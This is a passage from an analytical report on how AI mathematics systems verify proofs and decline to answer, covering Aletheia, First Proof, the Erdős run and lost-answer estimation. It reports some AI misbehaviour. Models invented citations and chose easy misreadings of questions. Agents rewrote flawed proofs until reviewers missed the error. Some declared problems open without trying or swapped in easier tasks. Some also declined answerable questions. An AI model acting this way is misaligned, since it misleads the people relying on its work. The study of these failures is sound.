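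The two guesses suggest different designs. If the reasoning misleads the model, the key step is hiding it from the verifier. If the model bluffs because it has learned to produce answers, asking it to criticize an answer should help even when it can see the reasoning. An experiment could vary these one at a time, but Feng and colleagues leave the cause open and report only that a separate check works in practice. The benefit isn't limited to Gemini. They cite Huang and Yang, whose system of a solver and a verifier raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

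The attempt limit affects reliability as well as cost, because each extra attempt is another chance for the verifier to approve a wrong proof. Suppose a system faces 100 problems. On 50 of them, each draft has a 30% chance of being right, and the system can't solve the other 50. The verifier approves 80% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones, and attempts are independent. These invented figures give the following averages.

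| Attempt limit | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 84 | 74% |
| 5 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 68% |
| 20 | 44 | 38 | 18 | 53% |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 adds 9 right answers and 22 wrong ones. After 5 attempts, the system has answered most of the problems it can solve, so later attempts go mainly to problems it can't. A developer who wants more coverage from such a loop needs a better verifier as well as more attempts. In a real loop, the attempts aren't independent, since the reviser starts from the earlier draft. Revising a draft should help with mistakes that are easy to fix, but it can also make the same mistake harder to see.

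Aletheia's verifier reads ordinary mathematical prose. Lean would be stricter, but *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean's libraries contain only a tiny part of the research literature, so a system that must write in Lean has fewer known results to build on. This drawback has become less serious. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. But a person still has to compare each formal statement with the intended question.

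### Results on two benchmarks

DeepMind tested Aletheia on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 Olympiad-style problems, and had human experts grade the proofs. Aletheia scored 95.1% overall and 98.3% on the 29 problems it answered. Declining had little effect on this test because it involved only one problem.

Aletheia abstained much more often on FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. It answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of its answers were right. If the exact figures are close to those limits, it solved about half of the problems, gave wrong answers to about one in nine and declined the other 40%.

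On both tests, Aletheia outscored Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system it is built on, at every amount of computation the researchers tried with the same base model. Aletheia's loop replaces rejected drafts with new ones, so it can raise overall accuracy, unlike a filter that only withholds answers. Its scores therefore reflect both better answers and better decisions about when to decline, as do the scores of abstention-trained models.

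Another comparison used 13 problems from the Erdős collection that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved 8 of them while using about twice as much computation per problem. This somewhat overstates Aletheia's advantage, because the comparison excluded problems that Aletheia missed, and Deep Think may have been able to solve some of those.

The errors that the verifier has to catch also changed during development. Without internet access, the model often invented references. In one proof about knots, it cited a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist. After DeepMind trained it to use Google Search and a web browser, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they don't contain, such as a "classical result" that isn't in the 1976 paper it named. These errors take longer to catch than invented papers, which a quick search exposes, because a checker has to read the paper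 to find that the result is missing. Giving the model Python only slightly reduced its calculation errors, probably because it already made few.

### The first round of First Proof

First Proof's organizers published ten research questions on February 5, 2026, and released their own solutions late on February 13. Abouzaid and colleagues later explained that they treated this first round as an experiment. They didn't enforce rules or grade the entries, so the verdicts below come from the entrants and experts they consulted.

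The organizers did test some models themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were right. A reader of all ten would have had to find and reject the other eight. A nearly identical proof for Problem 9 turned out to exist in the literature.

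Feng and colleagues entered two versions of Aletheia. Version A used the February 2026 base model of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and version B used a Gemini model from January. The team pasted in the questions word for word and did not intervene until the solutions were finished. Both versions answered the same six problems. The table compares their results with OpenAI's own assessment, as of February 20, of the proofs it submitted.

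| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | No answer | No firm claim |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | No answer | No answer | No firm claim |
| 4 | No answer | No answer | Probably right |
| 5 | Right | Misread the question | Probably right |
| 6 | No answer | No answer | Probably right |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Right | No firm claim |
| 8 | Inadequate | Right (disputed) | No firm claim |
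| 9 | Right | Right | Probably right |
| 10 | Right | Right | Probably right |

Version A got four of its six answers right, for a conditional accuracy of 67% and an overall accuracy of 40%. Version B got five of its six right, for 83% and 50%. At least two academic mathematicians judged the answers to each problem, and some of these mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google. They counted a proof as right if a journal could publish it after minor revisions.

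The dispute over Problem 8 was about that standard. Five of seven experts accepted version B's proof, and the other two considered it incomplete. None of the seven said the argument contained an error, but most found parts of two steps vague, including one that joins local pieces of a surface smoothly along its edges. If the two dissenters had prevailed, version B would have had the same scores as version A.

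Problem 7, the hardest for Aletheia, shows how a wrong proof can pass the verifier. Version A relied on the claim that if a space has a certain two-fold symmetry that leaves no point fixed, then a number called its Euler characteristic is even. The usual reason is that this number is twice the Euler characteristic of the space obtained by merging each pair of matching points. This rule requires the original space to be finite in a suitable sense, which the proof never established. The organizers point out the same fallacy in their comments on the problem.

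Other AI checkers may struggle with this error too. Before testing its own checking agent on the proof, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* removed a second argument that depended on the flawed one and stated an assumption that the problem leaves implicit, because the agent was otherwise likely to object to something other than this error. Aletheia's verifier had no such help. Problem 7 required about ten times as much computation as Aletheia had ever needed before, partly because solutions took more rounds to pass the verifier. With the extra computation, version B solved a problem that a 2023 book had listed as open.

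The headline result of six problems solved comes from taking the better of two answers to each problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose. The choice mattered for Problems 5, 7 and 8, where only one of the two answers was right. Choosing at random would have given four or five right answers on average, and a user without the relevant expertise could do little better. Someone using only one version of Aletheia should expect results closer to the four or five in the table.

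### A second check and the human verdicts

Aletheia's answers went through another filter before anyone read them. Following a fixed prompt to act as a journal referee, Gemini 3 Deep Think classified each solution as correct, fixable or wrong, and rewrote the fixable ones. It withheld version B's proof of Problem 3 as wrong, rewrote version A's answers to Problems 5 and 7, and approved all the others.

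The flawed proof of Problem 7 therefore passed two AI checks and a rewrite. The final check also approved version A's inadequate proof of Problem 8 and version B's misreading of Problem 5. If it was right about Problem 3, it caught one of the four unacceptable solutions that reached it. Its instructions were to make sure that every citation gave a precise statement number, but it approved version A's solution to Problem 2, where two citations name a paper without a statement number. An ordinary program could check for missing numbers more reliably than another call to a language model.

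Quick human checks weren't very reliable either. Before the deadline, the team had recorded nine verdicts on the two versions, and it later changed three of them:

- For Problem 7, the team guessed that version B's long proof was wrong, because it arrived late and few people on the team knew the field. It was right.
- For Problem 8, three out of three experts accepted version A's proof after a quick look. On closer reading, experts found gaps in important places.
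- For Problem 10, a miscommunication led the team to record version A's correct solution as wrong.

An operator who tunes a filter on labels like the early ones would build some of the reviewers' mistakes into it. A second, slower reading of the closest cases is worth the extra time, especially when there are few labels.

The table's eight "no answer" entries also combine cases where Aletheia reported "No solution found" with cases where it ran out of time. One entry is for Problem 3, where the final check withheld a proof. In the cases that ran out of time, a longer run might have produced an answer, right or wrong.

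### Comparison with OpenAI's entry

OpenAI ran an internal model that was still in training and published a proof for every problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives at least five of the proofs a high chance of being correct. These include the proofs for Problems 4 and 6, which both versions of Aletheia declined to answer. So AI at the time could probably solve at least two of the four problems Aletheia left unanswered. Those two count as lost answers only if Aletheia wrote a correct proof and withheld it, which OpenAI's results can't show.

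Aletheia solved Problems 2, 7 and 8, which OpenAI did not claim to have solved. Together, the two entries probably solved eight of the ten problems. Version B and OpenAI each had about five right answers, but only one of version B's six solutions was wrong, compared with possibly as many as five of OpenAI's ten.

OpenAI told readers that it considered six of its proofs likely to be right, then withdrew its support for the proof of Problem 2 after seeing the organizers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Five of the original six were right, the same proportion as for version B. Aletheia used software to filter its answers, while people did OpenAI's filtering with help from outside experts.

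People were also more involved in producing OpenAI's proofs. Its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and picked the best of a few attempts at some problems. The model also kept improving during the week. By OpenAI's account, it solved Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers kept no clear transcripts, and that they had tested a later method without human prompting on only one proof. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what each company could achieve in a week than of whether declining to answer helped or hurt.

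### The run on 700 Erdős problems

The people who wrote the First Proof questions already knew the solutions. From December 2 to 9, 2025, DeepMind had run an earlier version of Aletheia, with a weaker base model, on a less carefully prepared collection. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős left unsolved, and DeepMind used all 700 that the site then listed as open.

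Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct and declined the other 488 problems. Feng and colleagues found 12 of the 212 too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Mathematicians graded the remaining 200.

| Result | Solutions | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
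| Right as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier reduced the experts' reading by 70%, and the team says it couldn't have evaluated answers to all 700 problems. But a reader still had to read about 15 solutions for each one that answered Erdős's question. If a right answer earns one point, releasing the 200 solutions is better than releasing none only if each of the 187 that didn't answer it loses less than about a fourteenth of a point. A research team studying its own system might accept that many wrong answers, but a journal editor wouldn't.

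The human filtering was also rough. Most of the mathematicians who first read the solutions weren't experts in the relevant fields, and the team told them to work quickly even if that made their judgments less accurate. They passed 27 solutions on to specialists. Some of the 137 solutions judged wrong may therefore have been correct.

Most of the 13 successes weren't new mathematics. Aletheia found existing solutions to five of the problems in the literature and independently rediscovered solutions to three more. The other five results appeared to be new, though three of them settled only part of a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, also separates these five from the other eight. The count of new results was once nine, and it kept falling as the team searched the literature. The paper on Aletheia's design, which appeared in February, classifies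 one more result as a rediscovery, leaving four.

One of the rediscovered answers was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, rather than because they were hard. The researchers judged that no new solution was enough for a research paper on its own, although one, for Problem 1051, led to a paper when mathematicians generalized it with help from Aletheia and Deep Think.

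The team spent less time checking the proof than finding out whether a solution was new and whether it answered the intended question. A verifier that looks only at the reasoning can't do either job. The team also worried that a model might reproduce an argument it had seen in training without citing it, and searched Aletheia's logs for signs of this. The logs can show that the model didn't look up a solution during the run, but they can't rule out that it had learned one earlier.

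In the later First Proof results, 9 of 12 solutions across both versions were right, compared with 63 of 200 on the Erdős problems even when every valid proof is counted. Feng and colleagues see this as a promising increase in accuracy and credit improvements to both the base models and the harness. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from better checking, because the problems were so different. First Proof's questions had known solutions and careful statements, while the Erdős list included some very hard problems and many faulty statements.

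### How a valid proof can answer the wrong question

Of Aletheia's 63 valid Erdős proofs, 50 were of no use because they answered an unintended version of the question. In most cases, a technical term had more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site states which definitions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that information.

"Convolution", one of the terms that caused trouble, is a way of combining two functions. To find the combined function's value at 6, additive convolution uses pairs of positive whole numbers that add up to 6, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6. If both functions always equal 1, additive convolution gives 5 (from 1+5, 2+4, 3+3, 4+2 and 5+1) and Dirichlet convolution gives 4 (from 1×6, 2×3, 3×2 and 6×1). A conjecture that is deep for one kind may be trivial for the other.

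A verifier that reads the same wording as the generator can't determine which meaning Erdős intended. If it accepts the easier meaning, it may find no errors, because every step of the proof may be sound. The loop probably even favors such proofs, since they pass at once, while an attempt at the harder version is likely to contain a gap and go back for repair. In the design paper, Feng and colleagues report that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if it is obvious to an expert that nobody meant it.

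Sometimes the question itself is faulty. Erdős often stated problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Some errors still remained, including some from Erdős's own papers.

Problem 75, for example, concerns networks of points, some of them joined by lines. A network's chromatic number is the smallest number of colors needed to give every two joined points different colors. The problem is to find a network whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite part contains many points with no lines between them, which can therefore all share a color.

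Aletheia found a correct solution by applying a theorem from 2020. The team then asked outside experts, who pointed out that the intended problem also requires the network to have only ℵ₁ points. Erdős had included that condition in a 1982 paper but left it out of a 1995 paper, and the website had copied the later version accurately.

The missing condition matters. Another DeepMind model solved a stronger form of the problem, also without the condition, and its construction uses 2^ℵ₁ points. This is always more than ℵ₁, so the network is too large to answer the question Erdős meant to ask.

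The simplest precaution is to give the system the question author's definitions. The verifier can also list the possible readings of a question before it sees the answer, then flag any solution that works only for the easiest one. An expert could then compare a few sentences with the original intent before anyone spends a day on the proof. An unexpectedly short solution to a famous problem is a good reason to make that comparison first.

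### Asking the user for help

Aletheia takes a question and returns either a solution or nothing. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google DeepMind system, a workspace where AI agents pursue a research project for hours while a mathematician follows and directs them. Before the agents start, a coordinating agent discusses the question with the user and asks them to approve the project's goals, so the user can correct a misreading before the agents waste work on it.

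The coordinator then divides the project into workstreams, each of which must produce a written report. The software doesn't let an agent mark a report complete until every AI reviewer has approved it. Code must pass its tests and also satisfy a reviewer. If a report can't pass review, the system labels the workstream unfinished, shows the user a warning and keeps the draft.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around corners in a corridor. A computer search for an upper bound is too slow, and the reviewer keeps rejecting the code. The coordinator reports the difficulty and asks whether the user has an idea for ruling out more cases. The user suggests one and the agents continue, whereas a system like Aletheia would have stopped at the rejection.

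Keeping rejected drafts can be valuable. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. A finite presentation describes a group by a finite list of generators and relations. The problem was whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system returned a proof but marked it incorrect because one of its reviewers had found a gap. Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof that every finite group does have such a presentation.

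A filter that deleted the flawed draft wouldn't have removed a correct answer, but it would have removed the idea that solved the problem. When the user is an expert, an operator can show a proof without claiming it is correct. This works less well for a user who can't judge the gap in the proof. Lackenby also found that the system works best when the user knows the field.

The system scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored 19%. For this test, the developers switched off requests for help and made the coordinator give an answer within 48 hours, so the score measures how much the agents and reviewers improve the system's answers and is little evidence of how well it recognizes failure. The system also had no limit on computation, unlike most of the models tested earlier.

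Requiring approval from reviewers creates two problems. The first is that an agent that can't repair an argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, but the resulting proofs can be hard for people to untangle too. The second is that the agents and reviewers may never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. An attempt limit like Aletheia's stops the endless revisions, but a proof with a well-hidden error can still pass before the limit is reached. Developers can check for hidden errors by giving the final version to a reviewer that took no part in the earlier rounds, ideally one based on a different model.

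## Measuring how many right answers are lost

The AI co-mathematician saves its rejected drafts, so Lackenby was able to rescue one of them. An operator can also use saved drafts to estimate how many right answers a filter withholds.

### Grading a sample of the declined problems

The procedure has four steps:

1. For every problem, save the answer the system would have given, its confidence score and, if the system declined, the reason.
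2. Draw a random sample of the declined problems.
3. Mix these drafts with released answers, and have graders mark them all without knowing which are which.
4. Multiply the share of sampled drafts that are right by the number of declined problems.

Suppose a system faces 1,000 problems and answers 600, getting 480 right. Graders mark 100 of the 400 withheld drafts and find 15 right, so the estimate is 15% of 400, or 60 lost answers. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 9% to 24%, or from 35 to 94 lost answers. Without the filter, the system would have gotten about 540 right, so the filter withheld about one in nine of its right answers.

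On a benchmark with an answer key, the operator can grade everything and skip the sampling. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, give a formula for this case:

lost answers = accuracy without the filter − coverage × (1 − risk).

With the figures above, this is 54% − 60% × 80% = 6% of all problems, or 60 again.

Right answers are usually more common just below the threshold than far below it, so operators may want to sample more heavily there. They then have to weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose 100 of the 400 drafts scored just below the threshold and 300 scored much lower, and graders mark 50 from each group. If 15 of the first 50 and 5 of the second 50 are right, the estimate is 30% of 100 plus 10% of 300, or 60. Pooling the samples would give 20% of 400, or 80, which is too high.

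Most withheld drafts are wrong, so a lenient grader can badly inflate the estimate of lost right answers. If 340 of the 400 drafts are wrong and the grader passes 10% of them, the count includes 34 wrong answers along with the 60 right ones. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the failed proofs in the QEDBENCH comparison, and at that rate it would add about 129 wrong answers. For proofs, a model can pick out drafts that deserve a closer look, but experts should do the counting.

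### When there is no draft to grade

A model that decides for itself whether to answer may decline without writing a draft. The operator can ask again and require a best guess, but the new prompt may change the answer, so a forced answer only approximates the one the model withheld. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions with and without an option to decline. When GPT-4o could decline, its original choice still ranked first among the four real answers only 82% of the time.

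If a loop like Aletheia's reaches its attempt limit, graders can mark the last rejected draft, which is the closest thing to an answer. If the software failed or time ran out before the system finished a draft, there is nothing to mark, so the operator should count these problems separately and report a range. Suppose 50 of the 400 declined problems have no draft, and sampling suggests 50 lost answers among the other 350. The total is then between 50 and 100. It is risky to assume that the missing drafts would have been right as often as the others, because searches tend to run out of time on the harder problems. The operator can rerun some of these problems with a longer limit, but should report the result separately because it describes a system with more time.

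People who test a commercial system from outside usually can't see the answers it withholds. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat these answers as missing data and estimate the score a system would have had if it couldn't decline. Their example is a customer choosing between two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that declines some images and a paid version that answers everything, and the customer has tried only the free versions. The estimate is possible only if every input has some chance of getting an answer. If a system always declines a certain kind of problem, its visible answers can't show how many of its hidden answers to those problems are right.

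A developer can create that chance deliberately by releasing a random 10% of the drafts below the threshold, in a test where wrong answers do no harm. If 40 drafts are released and 6 are right, each right one represents ten, so the estimate is again 60. Choe and colleagues use more efficient estimators that also predict the missing scores from the inputs. They add that the test problems must be independent of the system's training data.

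*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses another design, which doesn't need the hidden answers. It asks each multiple-choice question about Arctic science in two versions, one that includes the right answer and one that replaces it with another wrong option. Declining the first version is a false abstention, and choosing an option in the second is a false commitment. A false abstention isn't always a lost answer, since the model might have chosen wrongly. But the two results together distinguish a model that declines when no option is right from one that declines often in both versions.

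### Drawing the risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve describes the system at every threshold, whereas a count of lost answers covers only one. Drawing the curve involves sorting the graded answers from the highest confidence score to the lowest, releasing them one at a time, and calculating the coverage and risk so far after each release. The table shows these calculations for ten answers, six of them right.

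| Score | Grade | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Risk | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 0.94 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 4 |
| 0.86 | Right | 40% | 1 | 25.0% | 3 |
| 0.81 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% | 2 |
| 0.74 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 1 |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% | 1 |
| 0.58 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% | 0 |
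| 0.45 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40.0% | 0 |

The curve doesn't have to rise steadily. The third most confident answer is wrong, so the risk is 33% at 30% coverage but 17% at 60%. An operator with a risk limit of 20% should set the threshold at 0.74, which releases six answers and withholds one right answer. If several answers have the same score, as often happens with stated confidence, the operator has to release all of them or none.

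The area under the curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the average of the risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage. The ten risks in the table add up to 2.22, so the area is 0.222. The best ordering, with all six right answers first, would give 0.113. A random ordering would give 0.4 on average, because the expected risk would be 40% at every level of coverage.

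Confident errors increase this area the most. A wrong answer in first place counts toward the risk at all ten points, including the first few, where there are hardly any other answers to offset it. It adds 0.293 to the area, while a wrong answer in last place adds 0.01. If a grader mistakenly marked the first answer in the table as wrong, the area would rise from 0.222 to 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 that random ordering would give with five right and five wrong answers.

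*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with real image classifiers. On one dataset, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking scored better on the usual area because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. The paper proposes replacing risk with wrong answers released as a share of all problems. If straight lines join the points, starting from zero, the new area for the ten answers is 0.13, compared with 0.2 for random ordering. The grader's mistake would raise it to 0.225, still better than the 0.25 that random ordering would then give. This version seems safer for research mathematics, where test sets are small and experts sometimes change their verdicts.

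### Comparing systems at equal coverage

In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. To compare them, a tester can raise the second model's threshold until it also answers only 5%. If 99.5% of those answers are right, the second model is better at that coverage, and it can still answer 80% for users who accept more risk. If only 97% are right, the first model is better at 5%, but it might still be worse at 80% because risk–coverage curves can cross. To check, the tester would also have to lower the first model's threshold until it answers 80%.

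A comparison at such low coverage needs a very large test. With 1,000 questions, each model gives only 50 answers, and a 1% risk means half an error on average. Reliably telling a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk would take tens of thousands of questions. Comparing the models at a higher coverage is better if both can reach it. An operator with a fixed error limit can instead compare how many questions each model answers within that limit.

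Comparing filters at equal coverage also reveals when one is no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. As the random withholding example showed, such a filter lowers the share of questions answered wrongly but not the risk. Releasing five of the ten answers in the table at random would give three right and two wrong on average. Releasing the five with the highest scores gives four right and one wrong, so using the scores yields one more right answer and one fewer wrong one. A hallucination rate measured over all questions hides this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it counts a declined question the same as a right answer. Overall accuracy counts it the same as a wrong one.

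### Retries, selection and time limits

Developers often measure capability by overall accuracy, so a filter that only withholds answers makes a system look less capable. A system that tries again after each rejection can look more capable, because some of the new attempts succeed.

Retries also affect the count of lost answers. In the earlier example with a limit of five attempts, the verifier would reject about nine right drafts on average. But only three or four problems would end without an answer after the verifier had rejected a right draft. On the other problems where it rejected a right draft, it would accept a later draft. The operator should therefore count lost answers by problem rather than by draft.

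The best attempt limit depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A limit of twenty gives the highest overall accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the same loop scores 8 points with one attempt, 19 with five and 6 with twenty.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. Models kept writing solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, and a longer hidden set then checked whether it worked. The rate of false positives rose with the number of attempts, because later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where wrong solutions were more likely to pass the basic tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty,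 the best limit was zero.

More attempts also can't make a weak model's accepted answers more reliable. If 70% of the programs that pass the tests are right, no number of retries will match a stronger model that gets 75% right on its first try. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and false positives rose much more slowly for some than for others. The researchers also assumed that the tests never reject a right program, whereas a real verifier would reject some.

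Other systems write several drafts and select one. Developers may then report the share of problems on which at least one draft was right, which overstates how often the user gets a right answer. If each draft has a 5% chance of being right, ten independent drafts include a right one 40% of the time, but this helps the user only if the system selects it. Choosing the most common answer often fails when right answers are this rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems and found many on which right answers were rare.

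The operator can separate these losses by keeping three counts. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, at least one draft is right on 60, the selected draft is right on 50, and the system releases 45 of those 50 right answers. Poor selection has lost ten answers and the filter has lost five. Lowering the filter's threshold could recover only the five that the filter withheld.

A time limit also removes answers, regardless of whether they are right. Recording when each accepted answer arrives shows how much the limit matters. If nearly all the right answers come in the first hour of a four-hour run, extending it probably won't add many more. If they are still arriving steadily at the end, the limit accounts for part of the system's apparent lack of capability. Comparisons of coverage should give each system the same time or computing budget.

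### How large the loss can be

SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* noted that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues highlighted a much larger difference between two newer models, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Its share of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its share of right answers was only two points lower.

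The two-point drop is between different models, which may not be able to answer the same questions, so it doesn't measure how many right answers are lost. The other SimpleQA results described earlier give a better estimate because they compare one model, GPT-5-mini, under two instructions. It gave about a quarter fewer right answers when it was allowed to decline than when it was told to make its best guess.

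The trade-off was much worse in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They also used SimpleQA questions, but rewrote them as multiple-choice questions with four options. The table compares the results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, assuming that GPT-5-mini answered every question when told to guess.

| | GPT-5-mini, no options given | GPT-4o, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Right when told to answer | 21.8% | 63.7% |
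| Right when free to decline | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Wrong when free to decline | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| Share of right answers lost | 27% | 53% |
| Wrong answers withheld for each right answer lost | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| The same ratio if it had declined at random | 3.6 | 0.6 |

Abstaining removed more of GPT-4o's right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but declining the same number of questions at random would have cut them to about 15.8%, so almost all of the drop came from answering fewer questions.

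Some of this loss came from the setup. The prompt warned that it was better to be safe and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The lost answers also include lucky guesses among four options, which few users would miss. But GPT-4o's decisions also followed its own confidence only loosely. Its token probabilities, after calibration, had a very good AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. Yet it declined about half the time at 77% confidence, and the rate changed gradually on either side, so it declined some questions it was nearly sure about and answered others it doubted. A fixed threshold on the same probabilities would probably have lost far fewer right answers.

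Models can also decline without making a real attempt. With the *ResearchMath-14K* prompt described earlier, which demanded a committed attempt, non-attempts fell from 22% of responses to zero, and fabricated citations became much rarer. Since both fell together, calling a problem open was hardly a sign of care. The researchers also read a separate sample of 100 responses, of which 25 made no attempt at the question. Of these, 21 listed related work and declared the problem open, and the other 4 changed the task and presented the result as a solution. Calling a problem open can also be a mistake, because about 8% of the problems in the collection already have solutions.

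Skipping these questions probably lost few right answers. Two AI judges each marked only about 4% of 1,000 sampled attempts as correct. If the skipped questions were about as hard as the rest, attempting them all would have produced right answers to about 1% of all the questions. A mathematician would have had to read many wrong attempts to find each right one. The attempts were more useful as training material. Three models trained on attempts of this kind improved by an average of 4.0 points across five benchmarks, even though most of the attempts were wrong.

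### Who loses the most answers

An average can hide large differences between groups of users. Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial systems that choose the user's intent from a fixed list. The systems acted only when their confidence reached 90%, and otherwise passed the request to a person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right intent but still passed on the request in 22% of English cases and 32% of Swahili cases. For one request asking the time, it chose the right intent with 98% confidence in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have gotten an automatic answer.

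Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't close the gap. When the researchers tuned every threshold to a risk of 5%, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average for the other languages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that groups with high error rates get fewer answers when every group has the same error limit. It advises operators to monitor how many answers each group receives as well as how many are wrong. In the voice-assistant study, translating requests into English first reduced the gap at the 90% threshold from about 9–12 points to about 1, among requests that the systems got right in both languages.

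The loss can be much greater when the questions are harder. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on school and university questions that translators had put into 16 African languages. Held to its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. If its confidence scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8%. Low accuracy therefore explains about half of the shortfall, and poor confidence scores explain the rest. Recalibrating the scores made them match accuracy much better, but the share of questions a model could answer stayed essentially the same because the order of the scores didn't change.

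Part of the problem is the difficulty of the questions rather than their language. The confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.82 on all the English questions but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of them, where a filter based on the scores withholds right answers almost at random. Fewer right answers to hard problems therefore get through, both because the model solves fewer of them and because the scores barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

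Filtering makes the released answers less reliable for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers declined more often, but on one set of photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily. This happens when a classifier is confident in its wrong answers. For example, a classifier that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays may learn to rely on the tubes that doctors use to drain it. It can then confidently miss fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis, and a confidence threshold won't catch those errors. Training the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before adding the filter largely fixed the problem, but this requires group labels in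 the training data.

Losses can be uneven in research mathematics for the same reasons. Rare subjects have few graded answers, so an operator can't tell how well the confidence scores work there. Model judges that are too harsh in complex analysis and too generous in combinatorics would lose more right proofs in complex analysis. A filter that requires a Lean proof loses nearly every right answer in fields whose basic concepts Mathlib lacks. Operators should estimate lost answers separately by subject and difficulty, and sample the small subjects more heavily. If 20 of 400 declined problems come from one small field, a random sample of 100 would include only about five of them, so it makes sense to grade all 20.

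## Scoring tests so that declining is not punished

Users see a system's scores on public tests but rarely see the drafts it withholds. Most tests give a declined question the same zero as a wrong answer. Two recent tests, AA-Omniscience and the third round of First Proof, instead subtract points for errors and give zero for declining. AA-Omniscience has short factual questions, and the First Proof round had ten research problems in mathematics.

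### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

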